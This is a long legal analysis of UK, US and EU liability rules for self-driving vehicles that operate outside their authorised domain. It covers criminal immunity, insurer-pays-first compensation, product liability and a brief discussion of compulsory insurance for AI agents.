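A feature that needs no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator overseeing the journey. Under section 12, this no-user-in-charge operator is meant to have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, while the ASDE remains responsible for whether the vehicle can drive itself safely. One company may do both jobs.

Section 53 creates an offence of using a vehicle on a road with nobody in position to control it, unless an authorised no-user-in-charge feature is on throughout and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The offence covers anyone who causes or permits such use, so it could apply to a motorist who climbs into the back seat while a motorway feature drives, or to a company that sends out a driverless van without a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, rising to five if the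 vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they did not know the relevant facts and could not reasonably have been expected to.

### The motorway case in four versions

Suppose now that the Act is fully in force and the feature in the opening example is an authorised one, approved for motorways with a user-in-charge. (If it were a Level 2 feature, the person in the seat would be an ordinary driver and would have no immunity.)

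#### Innocent engagement

A user has just left the motorway and thinks the wide road into town still counts as one. They turn on self-driving, the system engages, and a few minutes later the car hits a pedestrian. Under the Act, the user has not committed careless or dangerous driving, because they were the user-in-charge and nobody had interfered with the car.

The ASDE has to explain to the regulator why the feature switched on. If the car drove worse than the law requires of a human driver, it has committed a traffic infraction, and the regulator can suspend the authorisation on that ground alone. Suspension could take the feature out of use in every car of the same type, whereas prosecuting one user would leave the faulty lock in all the other cars.

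The user's immunity does not depend on their being innocent. They would have it even if they had known that the feature was for motorways only and had pressed the button to see what would happen.

#### Tampering

This time the user has installed software that feeds the car a false position, so that it behaves as if it were still on the motorway. Both conditions in section 48(6) are met, so the user loses the immunity. In England and Wales, the user may also face prosecution for a new offence of dangerous interference that leads an authorised vehicle to commit a traffic infraction and kill or seriously injure someone. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

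A user who knew about the software loses the immunity even if a friend installed it. A new owner keeps the immunity if a previous owner installed the software and sold the car without mentioning it. Cases of suspicion are harder, because a buyer who notices that the feature works in places where it shouldn't may not "know" that anyone interfered with it.

Even if the user is guilty, the regulator can still act against the ASDE over the traffic infraction. It would have good reason to if the user could trick the system just by putting a weight on the seat.

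#### An ignored transition demand

A self-driving car may detect that the motorway is about to end and demand that the user take over, but the user may carry on watching a film. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to give the user at least 10 seconds to respond. At 70 mph a car covers about 310 metres in that time, so it would have to issue the demand at least that far before the end of the motorway. The Act sets no minimum, and the Department for Transport has asked whether there should be one.

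The user's immunity ends with the transition period. But suppose the car then drives on into town and hits the pedestrian. Section 7 requires the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and driving on into a town it can't handle isn't safe. If the collision resulted from a breach of that requirement, section 48(2) restores the user's immunity. The user only has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

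A user who ignores a demand to take over is responsible for what the car then does if it works properly, and the ASDE is responsible if the car is faulty. Early systems will probably stop gradually in their lane, and the Law Commissions thought the user could then be guilty of stopping unnecessarily on a motorway, or even of careless or dangerous driving. The user commits no offence if the car can park itself safely and legally at the roadside.

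A user who has had a stroke can't respond. The Law Commissions recommended a specific defence for this situation in Scotland, where existing law doesn't clearly excuse a driver whose emergency comes from inside their body. Part 2 of the Act doesn't include that defence.

#### A driverless vehicle that strays

In the last version, a delivery van with nobody inside is authorised to drive itself only on motorways. It takes the wrong exit, continues into town and hits the pedestrian. There is no user to prosecute. The ASDE answers for the van's failure to detect the end of its domain, and the licensed operator answers for any failure to notice and respond when the van left its route.

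The operator would probably not be guilty of the driverless-use offence. As worded, the exemption requires an authorised feature to be on and a licensed operator to be overseeing the journey, but it doesn't require the van to be somewhere it is authorised to drive itself. This seems reasonable if the van strayed. If the operator deliberately sent it through town to save time, the case looks much more like that of the haulage company that sends a vehicle down a muddy lane. The operator's punishment would then depend on its licence conditions, which the government has not yet written.

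### What is in force

Most of this is not yet in force. Under section 99 of the Act, the main provisions start only on days the Secretary of State appoints. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts have covered software since 1 January 2026. Most of Part 5, which creates permits for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that from 7 January 2027, businesses may not market a vehicle to UK users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless it is authorised or listed under the 2018 statute.

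The authorisation scheme is expected to start when the Act is fully implemented in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Secretary of State can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles and it has taken effect. The user's immunity has therefore not protected anyone yet, and no court has had to decide what counts as "deliberately interfering with equipment".

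Driverless cars may be carrying passengers before then. In May 2026 the government invited companies to apply for a pilot scheme of taxi-like and bus-like services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, describes companies testing in London that hope to launch later in the year what could be Europe's first fully driverless passenger services. The government grants the permits, but in London it needs Transport for London's consent, so a local body has some say over where the vehicles run. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. Section 1(3) reflects the same caution, since a vehicle that passes the self-driving test in one place doesn't necessarily pass it in another.

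### The rules still to come

The Department for Transport's call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, describes possible authorisation requirements. One is that a vehicle can recognise whether it is inside or outside its domain, based for example on the weather or the type of road. Another is that it can "recognise and enforce" its own safe operating parameters, such as its maximum operating life. The word "enforce" appears only in the second requirement, which may be an accident of drafting. But a car that recognises it is outside its domain and keeps driving would meet the first requirement, so the final rules should include enforcement in both.

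The department also asked whether geofencing should play a role in approving domains. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a vehicle's software can use to decide where a feature may run. It works for fixed limits, such as the end of a motorway, but not for conditions such as snow or faded lane markings. For those, the car needs its sensors or up-to-date information from elsewhere.

An ASDE may also want to expand a feature's domain through a software update, for example if experience shows that its motorway feature can handle other fast roads. The department asked when such a change should require reauthorisation. The Act already requires a varied authorisation to be one that the Secretary of State could grant anew, so the car would have to pass the self-driving test in the larger domain. Updates that change how a car drives without formally changing its domain are harder to deal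 with, since they could make the car less safe where it is already authorised.

Another idea from the Department for Transport would let a vehicle complete a journey that its domain only partly covers. A lorry might drive itself on motorways and A-roads, while a remote driver controls it on the smaller roads between the motorway and the depot. The automated system would never have to drive outside its domain, but the department notes that remote driving has its own risks, such as poor connections and drivers who can't fully sense what is around the vehicle. The government had not responded to the evidence by 28 July 2026, when Simmons & Simmons published its update.

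#### Safety principle 9

On 17 June 2026 the government published a draft of the statement that must take effect before authorisation can begin. The *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) proposes ten principles. The ninth is that self-driving vehicles should operate autonomously only "within the limits under which they are specifically designed to function". A vehicle should recognise those limits and have appropriate strategies for when it might exceed them. The ASDE would be responsible for compliance, as the regulated body that ensures the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test.

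This is the Law Commissions' "safe by design" idea in official form, but it is fairly weak as a legal rule. The Secretary of State must have "particular regard" to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can travel safely, but need not refuse every vehicle that falls short of one. The draft also leaves other rules to cover the safety of handing control back to a user.

Another problem with the wording is that the principle refers to the limits of a vehicle's *design*, while elsewhere in the consultation the government describes the idea as compliance with the limits of its *authorisation*. If a maker designs a feature for all fast roads and the Secretary of State authorises it only for motorways, a car that drives itself on another fast road is within its design limits but outside its authorisation. Referring to the authorised locations and circumstances would fix this.

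The principle has met little opposition from two professional and industry bodies. CIHT, the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, agreed with it and suggested no changes, although it wanted a higher overall standard than the draft's "careful and competent human drivers". It also asked the government to clarify the role of local authorities in decisions about operational design domains, since they will have to manage many of the consequences on their roads and often know about local hazards first. ITS UK, a membership body for the transport technology industry, supports the draft as a whole in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but argues that the principles need clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. For principle 9, that might mean measuring how often, and for how long, a test vehicle continues past the edge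 of its domain. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026.

### Do careless users get away with it?

The obvious objection to the Act is that it protects people who don't deserve it. A driver who knowingly starts a motorway feature in town, looks down at a screen and lets the car hit somebody seems at least as blameworthy as one who glances away from the road while driving manually, but only the second can be guilty of careless driving. In the first case, there may be no conviction at all if the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) has been honest with the regulator.

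The Law Commissions' reply works well for vague limits, because the threat of prosecution does little to help a user decide whether rain is "heavy". It works less well for a limit such as "motorways only", because most people can see whether they are on a motorway.

If a limit is simple and clear enough to convict a user for crossing it, the car can usually enforce it with a lock that keeps the system off outside that limit. A car with a map can distinguish a motorway from a town street more reliably than a distracted person can, and the lock works without the threat of prison. Making it an offence for users to cross the limit would then add little unless the lock failed, and it would give makers an excuse for poor locks.

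However, the Law Commissions did not always rely on design alone. They recommended making it an offence to be carried in a vehicle without a user-in-charge when its self-driving feature requires one, even though sensors can detect an empty driving seat. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the industry's trade body, had told them that technical solutions were no substitute for "legislation that clearly forbids" this. Legislation could also be needed for a simple limit on which roads a feature may be used on. If the law can require users to know that somebody must sit in the driving seat, it can probably require them to know that a motorway feature must not be used in town.

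The objection is also limited because the immunity covers only offences arising from how the car drives. The pedestrian can still sue a negligent user, and the user can still be prosecuted for tampering with the car or ignoring a transition demand. The objection is strongest when a user discovers that the lock is broken. Suppose a faulty update lets the motorway feature work in town, and the user, who knows it shouldn't, uses it for the school run every day until the car hits someone. The user hasn't tampered with the car, so they keep the immunity.

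A prosecutor might charge the user with using a vehicle in an obviously dangerous state, arguing that a car with a broken lock is dangerous to use outside the feature's authorised locations. But the Law Commissions designed that offence for problems such as bad loading and poor maintenance, and a court may not extend it to this case. A cleaner solution would be to add an exception to section 48 for users who actually know that a feature is running outside its authorised locations. The prosecution would have to prove that knowledge, so users who made honest mistakes about the road or the rain would still be protected. The ASDE would still answer for the broken lock, and makers would gain nothing by adding more conditions to a manual that few users read.

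## The case for paying the victim first and moving the loss afterwards

Suspending an authorisation or prosecuting a user does not replace the pedestrian's lost earnings. To win an ordinary negligence claim, the pedestrian has to show that somebody was careless, and a dispute about the conditions the system was designed for can make that harder. The maker can argue that the user should not have started a motorway feature in town. The user can reply that they reasonably assumed the road was suitable because the car allowed it. If the court accepts both arguments, the pedestrian may get nothing. The pedestrian also has the least evidence of anyone, because they saw a car coming and probably couldn't tell whether a person or software was driving.

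Under an insurer-pays-first scheme, the insurer compensates the pedestrian and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Somebody may still have to work out why the car was driving itself in town. But an insurer and a car maker can afford engineers and wait years for a judgment, which a person too badly injured to work usually can't.

Britain adopted this scheme in Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, in force since April 2021. Schedule 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* amends it to fit the new authorisation system, and the amendments will probably take effect when that system starts.

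### How the scheme works

Under section 2 of the 2018 Act, as amended, the insurer is liable if an authorised vehicle causes an accident while "driving itself" on a public road and an insured person is using it. With a conventional car, the driver is liable and the insurer covers that liability. Here the insurer is liable directly, so the pedestrian doesn't have to show that a driver was careless or a part was defective. German law also spares the victim from proving fault, but it makes the vehicle's keeper liable.

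The scheme also covers the user's injuries. Compulsory motor insurance normally pays for harm drivers do to other people but excludes their own injuries. That exclusion makes less sense when the person in the driving seat wasn't driving. The insurer must pay for death, injury and most property damage, but not for damage to the car itself or to goods it carries for payment.

Section 3 reduces the payout when the claimant was partly to blame. If the pedestrian ran into the road and a court puts their share of the blame at 20%, a £500,000 claim becomes £400,000. A software-driven car can't be careless in the legal sense, so under the Act, the court treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault when dividing the blame.

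Under the same section, the insurer owes the person in charge of the car nothing if the accident was "wholly due" to their negligence in allowing the car to begin driving itself when that was not appropriate. This exclusion is the only part of the scheme aimed directly at use outside the domain, and it is narrow. It applies to a user who starts a motorway feature in town, but not to one who starts it properly and leaves it on when the motorway ends. The user's negligence must also be the whole cause, so if the car should have refused to start the feature, the user can argue that the missing or faulty lock was a cause as well. Neither the exclusion nor the user's negligence reduces what the pedestrian receives.

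Section 4 allows a policy to exclude or limit cover for an insured person's own injuries if the accident resulted directly from software changes that the policy prohibits and that the person made or knew about. The policy may do the same if the person failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer must still pay the pedestrian in these cases, but it can recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy provides.

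Oddly, this means a driver who carelessly ignores an update could face a bill for the pedestrian's whole £500,000, while a driver who knowingly starts the feature in town probably won't. That is because the same policy has to cover the driver's own liability to other people, so any claim against them would come back to the insurer. It therefore matters a good deal which updates count as safety-critical. The insurance law firm DAC Beachcroft asks for rules on this, and on who must install the updates and how quickly, in *Call for Evidence*, its 2026 response to the Department for Transport.

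Section 5 lets the insurer recover from others. Once a judgment, arbitration or enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes, anyone else who was liable to the injured person is "under the same liability" to the insurer. The insurer therefore gets no better claim against the maker than the pedestrian had. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, the surplus goes to the pedestrian.

### Is a car outside its domain "driving itself"?

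The insurer is directly liable only if the car was "driving itself". Under section 8 of the 2018 Act as Parliament first passed it, a car drives itself if it is in a mode in which no individual is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored". A motorway feature arguably does need monitoring in a town street, because its maker never prepared it for pedestrians. On that reading, the insurer would not be directly liable for a crash outside the conditions the feature was designed for, and the pedestrian would again have to prove where those conditions ended.

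This always had a good answer. Section 3 refers to a person who lets a car "begin driving itself when it was not appropriate to do so", which would be close to impossible if a car could only drive itself where that was appropriate. The word "mode" also suggests that the test concerns the kind of feature in use, rather than how well it suits a particular street. But an insurer facing a large claim could still have disputed the point.

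The amended definition drops the monitoring test. A car now counts as driving itself whenever it is moving with an authorised self-driving feature engaged (switched on). The definition refers only to engagement, which each authorisation treats separately from where the feature may be used. So if the user presses the button in town and the feature comes on, the car counts as driving itself even if the feature is not authorised for use there.

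Other parts of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* support this reading. The exception to the user's criminal immunity covers a feature that is "engaged other than in the authorised locations and circumstances", so a feature can evidently be engaged outside them. The government's *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe this as a vehicle "driving itself outside of an authorised location or circumstance". The notes don't discuss the new definition. They describe the changes to the 2018 Act as replacing the old list of automated vehicles and updating some references, which understates the importance of an amendment that determines whether many victims can use the scheme.

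A badly written authorisation could bring the problem back. Suppose it defined a feature as engaged only when the user has pressed the button *and the car is on a motorway*. At the end of the slip road, the feature would no longer be engaged in law, even if it was still steering the car.

Something similar could happen after a transition demand. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that a system should stop counting as engaged when the transition period ends. If an authorisation followed that advice, a car that asked its user to take over, got no response and drove on into town would no longer be "driving itself" when it hit the pedestrian. The 2024 Act doesn't seem to be drafted on that basis, since it removes the user's immunity at that point, which would hardly be necessary if the feature had already disengaged. It would be safest for every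 authorisation to treat a feature as engaged for as long as it is controlling the car.

### Victims the scheme can miss

The pedestrian still has to prove that the car caused the accident, at least in part. Causation is easy to prove if the car hit them, but harder if the car stops in its lane at the edge of its domain and a third car hits a second one behind it. When the Law Commissions consulted on a similar case, respondents disagreed about whether "caused" implies some fault in how the automated car behaved. Most insurers wanted guidance so that they could price the risk, while many lawyers preferred to leave the question to the courts. The commissions decided that the Act was "good enough for now" and that it was better to wait for real cases.

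DAC Beachcroft warns that the 2018 Act will not apply to a car that has lost its authorisation to drive itself, and that liability will then move from the insurer back to the operator. This seems right if the Secretary of State withdraws the authorisation, but not if they only suspend it. Under section 9 of the 2024 Act, a suspended vehicle stops counting as authorised only for certain listed purposes, and the insurer's liability isn't one of them.

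A user who couldn't reasonably have known about the withdrawal keeps their criminal immunity, but no matching rule preserves the pedestrian's claim against the insurer. The pedestrian would have to prove negligence by a user who reasonably believed the car could still drive itself. Adding an equivalent rule to the 2018 Act would fix this.

The victim also has no direct claim if nobody has insured the use of the car. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry's insurer of last resort, pays victims of uninsured drivers of conventional cars, but only where there is a claim against a driver. When a car is driving itself, there may be no liable driver. The Law Commissions recommended equivalent protection for victims of uninsured self-driving cars, and everyone who responded on this point agreed. The Commissions wanted the government to resolve the issue before authorising the first vehicle.

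Insurers might also try to sell policies that cover self-driving only within the authorised domain. Section 2 ought to defeat that restriction, because the liability it imposes cannot be limited by a policy term "or in any other way", apart from the software exclusions. But the amended Act applies only when an "insured person" is using the car, and an insurer could argue that someone using self-driving outside the domain was not insured for that use. The government could prevent the dispute by requiring every policy on an authorised car to cover its self-driving features wherever they engage.

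### Who ends up paying

Suppose a user in town turns on an authorised self-driving feature designed for motorways, and the car hits a pedestrian who was not at fault. The pedestrian loses £500,000, and the user, who is also hurt, loses £50,000. The insurer pays the pedestrian in full regardless of why the feature was on, but what the user gets and what the insurer can recover depend on the reason.

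In the first case, a user was careless in a car with a defective lock, and a court puts 40% of the blame on the user and 60% on the maker. The lock was part of the cause, so the bar in section 3 does not apply, and the user gets £30,000 after a 40% reduction. The insurer can claim that £30,000 from the maker, along with the pedestrian's £500,000. But the user was also liable to the pedestrian, so the maker can presumably claim 40% of the £500,000 back from the user, and the user's policy should cover it. The insurer would then owe the maker £200,000, so in practice the two would probably settle on £330,000, with £300,000 for the pedestrian's claim and £30,000 for the user's.

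The table compares this with four other versions, leaving out legal costs.

| Why the feature was on in town | Pedestrian receives | User receives | Insurer's final loss | Maker's final loss | User's final loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defective lock and careless user | £500,000 | £30,000 | £200,000 | £330,000 | £20,000 |
| Defective lock and honest mistake | £500,000 | £50,000 | £0 | £550,000 | £0 |
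| Honest mistake, but insurer can't prove a defect | £500,000 | £50,000 | £550,000 | £0 | £0 |
| User wholly to blame, no defect | £500,000 | £0 | £500,000 | £0 | £50,000 |
| User changed the software, which the policy prohibits | £500,000 | £0 | Up to £500,000 | £0 | £50,000 or more |

The table's tampering case is based on a policy with every exclusion the Act allows. The insurer may then claim the whole £500,000 from the user, but few private drivers could pay it.

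After an honest mistake, the maker loses either £550,000 or nothing, depending on whether the insurer can prove that the lock was defective. Under the scheme, the insurer has to prove this instead of the pedestrian.

### Can insurers get the money back?

To recover from the maker, the insurer must usually show that the car was defective or the maker negligent. The Law Commissions listed several problems with using the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It is unclear how far the Act covers software updates that arrive without a physical medium, and an opaque algorithm makes it hard to prove a defect or its effect. The maker has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Claims also expire ten years after the product went into circulation, and many cars last longer. If a twelve-year-old car drives itself into town and injures a pedestrian, its insurer must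 pay the pedestrian but may have no product liability claim left.

The commissions were fairly unconcerned about this because they expected insurers and makers to settle many claims out of court. That is plausible for companies that will deal with each other over hundreds of crashes. But settlements depend on what each side thinks would happen in court, so a weak legal claim should produce a low settlement.

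#### Access to data

The insurer also needs data, and the maker holds much of it. The Law Commissions recommended recording the time and place whenever a self-driving feature switches on or off, issues a transition demand or detects a collision. The on and off records matter especially for pedestrians, because collision detectors may miss a low-energy impact with a person. UN Regulation 157 only requires enough storage for about six months of events. The commissions wanted makers to keep the data for 39 months, to cover the usual three-year limit for bringing a claim plus three months to find the records. They thought this affordable because the log is a text file with roughly 5,000 entries a year.

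These records should be enough for an insurer to pay the pedestrian. They would show that the feature was on and where it started, but not why the lock failed or how the software interpreted the person in the road. An insurer needs that missing evidence to recover the money from the maker, and makers have an obvious reason not to volunteer it. Makers told the commissions they worried that insurers would use claims settlement as a pretext to look for product liability evidence. Insurers feared that makers would withhold data to push customers towards a favoured insurer.

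The commissions recommended a legal duty to give insurers whatever data they need "to decide claims fairly and accurately". To be useful outside the domain, that duty should expressly cover the insurer's claim against the maker, with protection for trade secrets. Disputes would still be expensive even with the data. DAC Beachcroft expects extra costs for storage, expert analysis and arguments over whether evidence is admissible. It reports that police investigations of serious and fatal crashes already take 18 to 24 months, and expects those involving automated vehicles to take longer. These delays are a reason to pay the victim first, since the victim would otherwise have to wait too.

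#### Weaker deterrence

If insurers rarely recover, makers have less reason to build good locks, and all motorists pay for the crashes through their premiums. Weak recovery shouldn't discourage makers from fitting cheap locks, but it could discourage more expensive improvements. In the earlier example, a trip outside the domain caused £100 of expected harm, and a £2 lock prevented £90 of it. A maker would still gain from installing the lock if it expected to pay for more than about 2% of the harm. It would gain from a £30 sensor that prevented the same harm only if it expected to pay for more than a third.

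Regulation can make up some of the difference. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State can suspend authorisations and impose fines, and can also issue redress notices when a company breaches its regulatory requirements and road users suffer loss or even "inconvenience". Higher premiums for crash-prone models would also help, but they would take effect slowly for a new model with few crashes on record.

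The user also has less to lose. The Law Commissions note that a crash in self-driving mode is unlikely to affect the user's no-claims bonus. Insurers could change that by raising premiums for users who repeatedly start a feature outside its domain, if they can get the data.

A more basic objection is that motorists shouldn't have to insure a car maker's software. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, argue that the case for compulsory driver insurance in the United States will weaken as fewer crashes result from driver negligence. They expect liability to move towards manufacturers, who are better able to cover their own losses. This makes sense for driverless taxis. But if a privately owned car drives itself on the motorway and has a human driver in town, separate insurers for the two modes would have a reason to argue over which one was in use. A single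 policy covering both would allow an injured pedestrian to be paid before that dispute is settled.

### Compulsory insurance for AI agents

Weil and colleagues also recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, comparing it to motor insurance as a way to guarantee victims a minimum level of protection. An insurer-pays-first scheme would have one advantage for general-purpose agents, which have no clear domain. The victim would only have to show that the agent was running and caused the loss, much as the pedestrian has to show that the driving feature was engaged. The insurer could later take up with the business or the developer whether the business should have given the agent that task.

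But the scheme doesn't transfer easily to AI agents. The 2018 Act covers injury and property damage, whereas an agent that sends a wrong payment or leaks a customer list may cause purely financial losses, which are harder to cap and can spread to many people. Victims also may not know who was running the agent, whereas a car can be traced by its number plate. Agents are also likely to fail together. Weil and colleagues expect many firms to build their agents on a few general-purpose models, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses in the same week. They warn that the largest AI losses could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and test the limits of what anyone can insure.

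In the voluntary insurance market, Armilla began offering cover in 2025, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. But Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A business could therefore be running an AI agent without knowing that its ordinary policy no longer covers harm the agent causes.

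Compulsory cover would have to restrict such exclusions, as the 2018 Act does, or victims' compensation would again depend on the terms of the policy. It would make most sense to start with agents whose mistakes can injure strangers or damage their property, such as those that control machinery, because insurers already know how to value those losses. An agent that sorts one company's invoices mostly puts that company's money at risk, and the company can decide whether to insure against that risk.

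## The case for asking what use was foreseeable, as product liability law does

An insurer that has compensated the pedestrian can usually recover the money from the maker only by showing that the car was defective. Product liability law doesn't excuse a maker simply because somebody used its product against the instructions. Courts look at whether the maker could have expected that use, and whether it could reasonably have made the product safer. If both are true, the maker must bear at least part of the loss.

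### What a written limit proves

The manual for a pavement delivery robot might forbid using it in snow. The maker knows the robot best, so the ban would be good evidence that the robot is unsafe in snow, or at least untested in it. A courier firm that sent the robot out in a blizzard would struggle to claim that it didn't know of the risk.

But the same line in the manual shows that the maker thought about snow, since there is little point in forbidding something no customer would do. The line helps the maker prove that it gave a warning, but makes it very hard for the maker to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the use.

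A maker is liable for foreseeable harm only if it also had a reasonable way to prevent it. The maker of a kitchen knife can foresee that somebody will stab someone, but can't make a knife that cuts vegetables and can't injure people. The robot's maker had a reasonable way to prevent the harm if the robot already received weather forecasts and could have used them to stay in the depot.

A maker therefore gains much less by writing a narrow manual. If courts look at foreseeable use, excluding snow in the manual doesn't end the claim, and a maker that leaves out the £2 lock from the earlier example may have to pay for the harm the lock would have prevented. A maker that fits the lock has probably made a product that isn't defective, so it pays £2 and the remaining £10 of harm falls on the operator or the victim.

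There is political support in the UK for moving responsibility in this direction. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their AI systems. The committee thinks these businesses are often less powerful and less able to spot risks, and it wants whoever can best prevent harm to be responsible. That won't always be the maker, because a courier firm, for example, can check the local weather more easily.

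### Design, warnings and misuse in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so it varies by state. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises it in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Restatement is not binding, but it has influenced many courts.

Section 2 of the Restatement describes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a robot with a badly soldered brake circuit. It has a design defect if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and not using that design made the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if the same is true of reasonable instructions or warnings. Disputes about use outside the conditions a system was designed for will mostly concern design and warnings.

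To prove a design defect, the claimant usually needs an engineer to describe the alternative. For the robot, that might be software that keeps it in the depot when the forecast is bad. The court then compares the harm this would prevent with its cost and any loss of usefulness. On the earlier figures, the £2 lock is clearly reasonable, but adding a £15 sensor is not, because it could prevent only the remaining £10 of harm.

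Some states make this easier for claimants. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Juries there can sometimes rely instead on what ordinary consumers expect, but *Soule v. General Motors* (1994, in Open Casebook's *Class 9*) limits this to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Few people know from experience how well a delivery robot should brake on ice, so a jury would probably have to weigh the risks and benefits.

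#### Why a warning may not be enough

If the manual clearly forbids use in snow, the claimant will probably lose a claim that the warnings were inadequate. The maker will also want to argue that the design can't be defective, because nobody would have been harmed if the customer had obeyed the manual. The Restatement's commentary rejects this argument. A maker that can reasonably design out a risk should do so, rather than leave much of it in place and warn about it. Users may never see the warning, may not be paying attention, or may have too little reason to obey it. For example, a courier firm with forty parcels left to deliver on 23 December has a strong reason to ignore a warning about snow.

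The leading case is the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded and severely injured him. A label on the tyre warned against this, but the tyre's bead, the edge that grips the rim, was prone to breaking. Other manufacturers had already switched to a safer bead, and witnesses testified that it would have prevented the injuries.

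In the oral argument transcribed in the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996), Goodrich's lawyer called Martinez's use of the tyre "an obvious misuse of the tire" and said that Goodrich had never meant it for a rim of the size he used. In effect, Goodrich had defined the tyre's domain by one condition, the size of the rim, and Martinez had used it outside that domain. The court ruled for Martinez, holding that an adequate warning does not conclusively prove that a product is free of defects. The same disagreement recurs in the litigation over Tesla's driver-assistance features.

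A claimant can lose even after showing that the misuse was foreseeable and that a safer design existed. In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court applied a test under which the product's risks must also outweigh its utility. The case concerned an aerial lift that tipped over and killed a worker on its raised platform after a colleague tried to move it, despite warnings. The court found some evidence of a safer design but ruled for the maker because the danger was obvious and such accidents were very rare. The robot's maker could make a similar argument if customers almost never sent it out in snow, but the argument would be weak if they did so every winter.

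#### Sharing the loss

Misuse can help the maker's case even when it isn't a complete defence. If the misuse was so bizarre that the maker had no reason to design for it, the product may not be defective. If a safer design, such as one with a lock, would not have prevented the harm, the defect didn't cause it. And if the product was defective but the user was also careless, courts in most states divide the loss between the maker and the user by percentage of fault.

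*General Motors v. Sanchez* (1999) concerned a rancher who died when his truck rolled backwards and pinned him against a gate. A jury found the truck defective but put half the blame on the rancher, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld that division. The court held that users have no duty to search for hidden defects, but that other carelessness can reduce what they recover. The rancher could have taken ordinary precautions to keep the truck from moving, such as setting the parking brake.

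In both *Martinez* and *Sanchez*, the person who ignored the safety advice was also the victim. A pedestrian hit by a courier firm's robot has never seen the manual and didn't choose to send the robot out, so their claim against the maker ought to be stronger than Martinez's. But the firm's carelessness can still reduce what the pedestrian receives from the maker, because in many states a defendant pays only its own share of the damages.

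American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc gives the example of an online gambling app that counted as a product in one state but not in another. This disagreement is unlikely to affect someone injured by a physical robot, but it matters a good deal for AI agents. Duffourc also argues that the usual defect tests work poorly for AI components because they exhibit "behavior", whereas traditional products have static conditions. Claims about missing locks partly avoid this difficulty, because the claimant does not have to explain why the software drove as it did in order to show that the maker left out the lock.

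### The new European Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules dating from 1985. It applies to products that makers place on the market after 9 December 2026, so two identical robots sold a month apart may come under different rules. Member states must pass legislation to implement it by that date. If one is late, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company under the Directive itself, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Member states can't adopt stricter or more lenient rules unless the Directive allows it.

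Under the Directive, software counts as a product even if customers use it over the internet, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Its term "economic operator" mostly means manufacturers, importers and sellers, not the operator who decides where to send a robot.

#### Foreseeable use and foreseeable misuse

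Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose a better design, although doing so would often help. Courts must consider the product's instructions and its "reasonably foreseeable use".

The European Commission's 2022 proposal, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, included misuse in this test by referring to "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product". The final article omits "misuse", but the Directive's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them, largely restores it. The preamble states that foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse in concentration by someone using machinery. It also states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

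This wording clearly helps if a dispatcher fails to notice that rain has turned to snow. It helps less if a manager reads the ban on snow and ignores it to save the Christmas deliveries, a decision that is unreasonable but predictable. A maker could argue that the Directive protects only against excusable mistakes. The better answer is that the pedestrian's safety shouldn't depend on whether the manager had a good excuse, but the text doesn't settle the point.

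Another part of the preamble, on obvious malfunctions, says foreseeable use includes the results of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". The word "lawful" could help makers avoid liability in Germany, where the law allows a driver to use an automated function only as intended. If a driver uses a motorway feature in town, the maker might argue that the use was unlawful and therefore not reasonably foreseeable. If that argument succeeded, the limits in the maker's own system description would protect it. Courts would do better to follow the passage on misuse, which does not require the behaviour to be lawful.

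#### Updates, learning and modification

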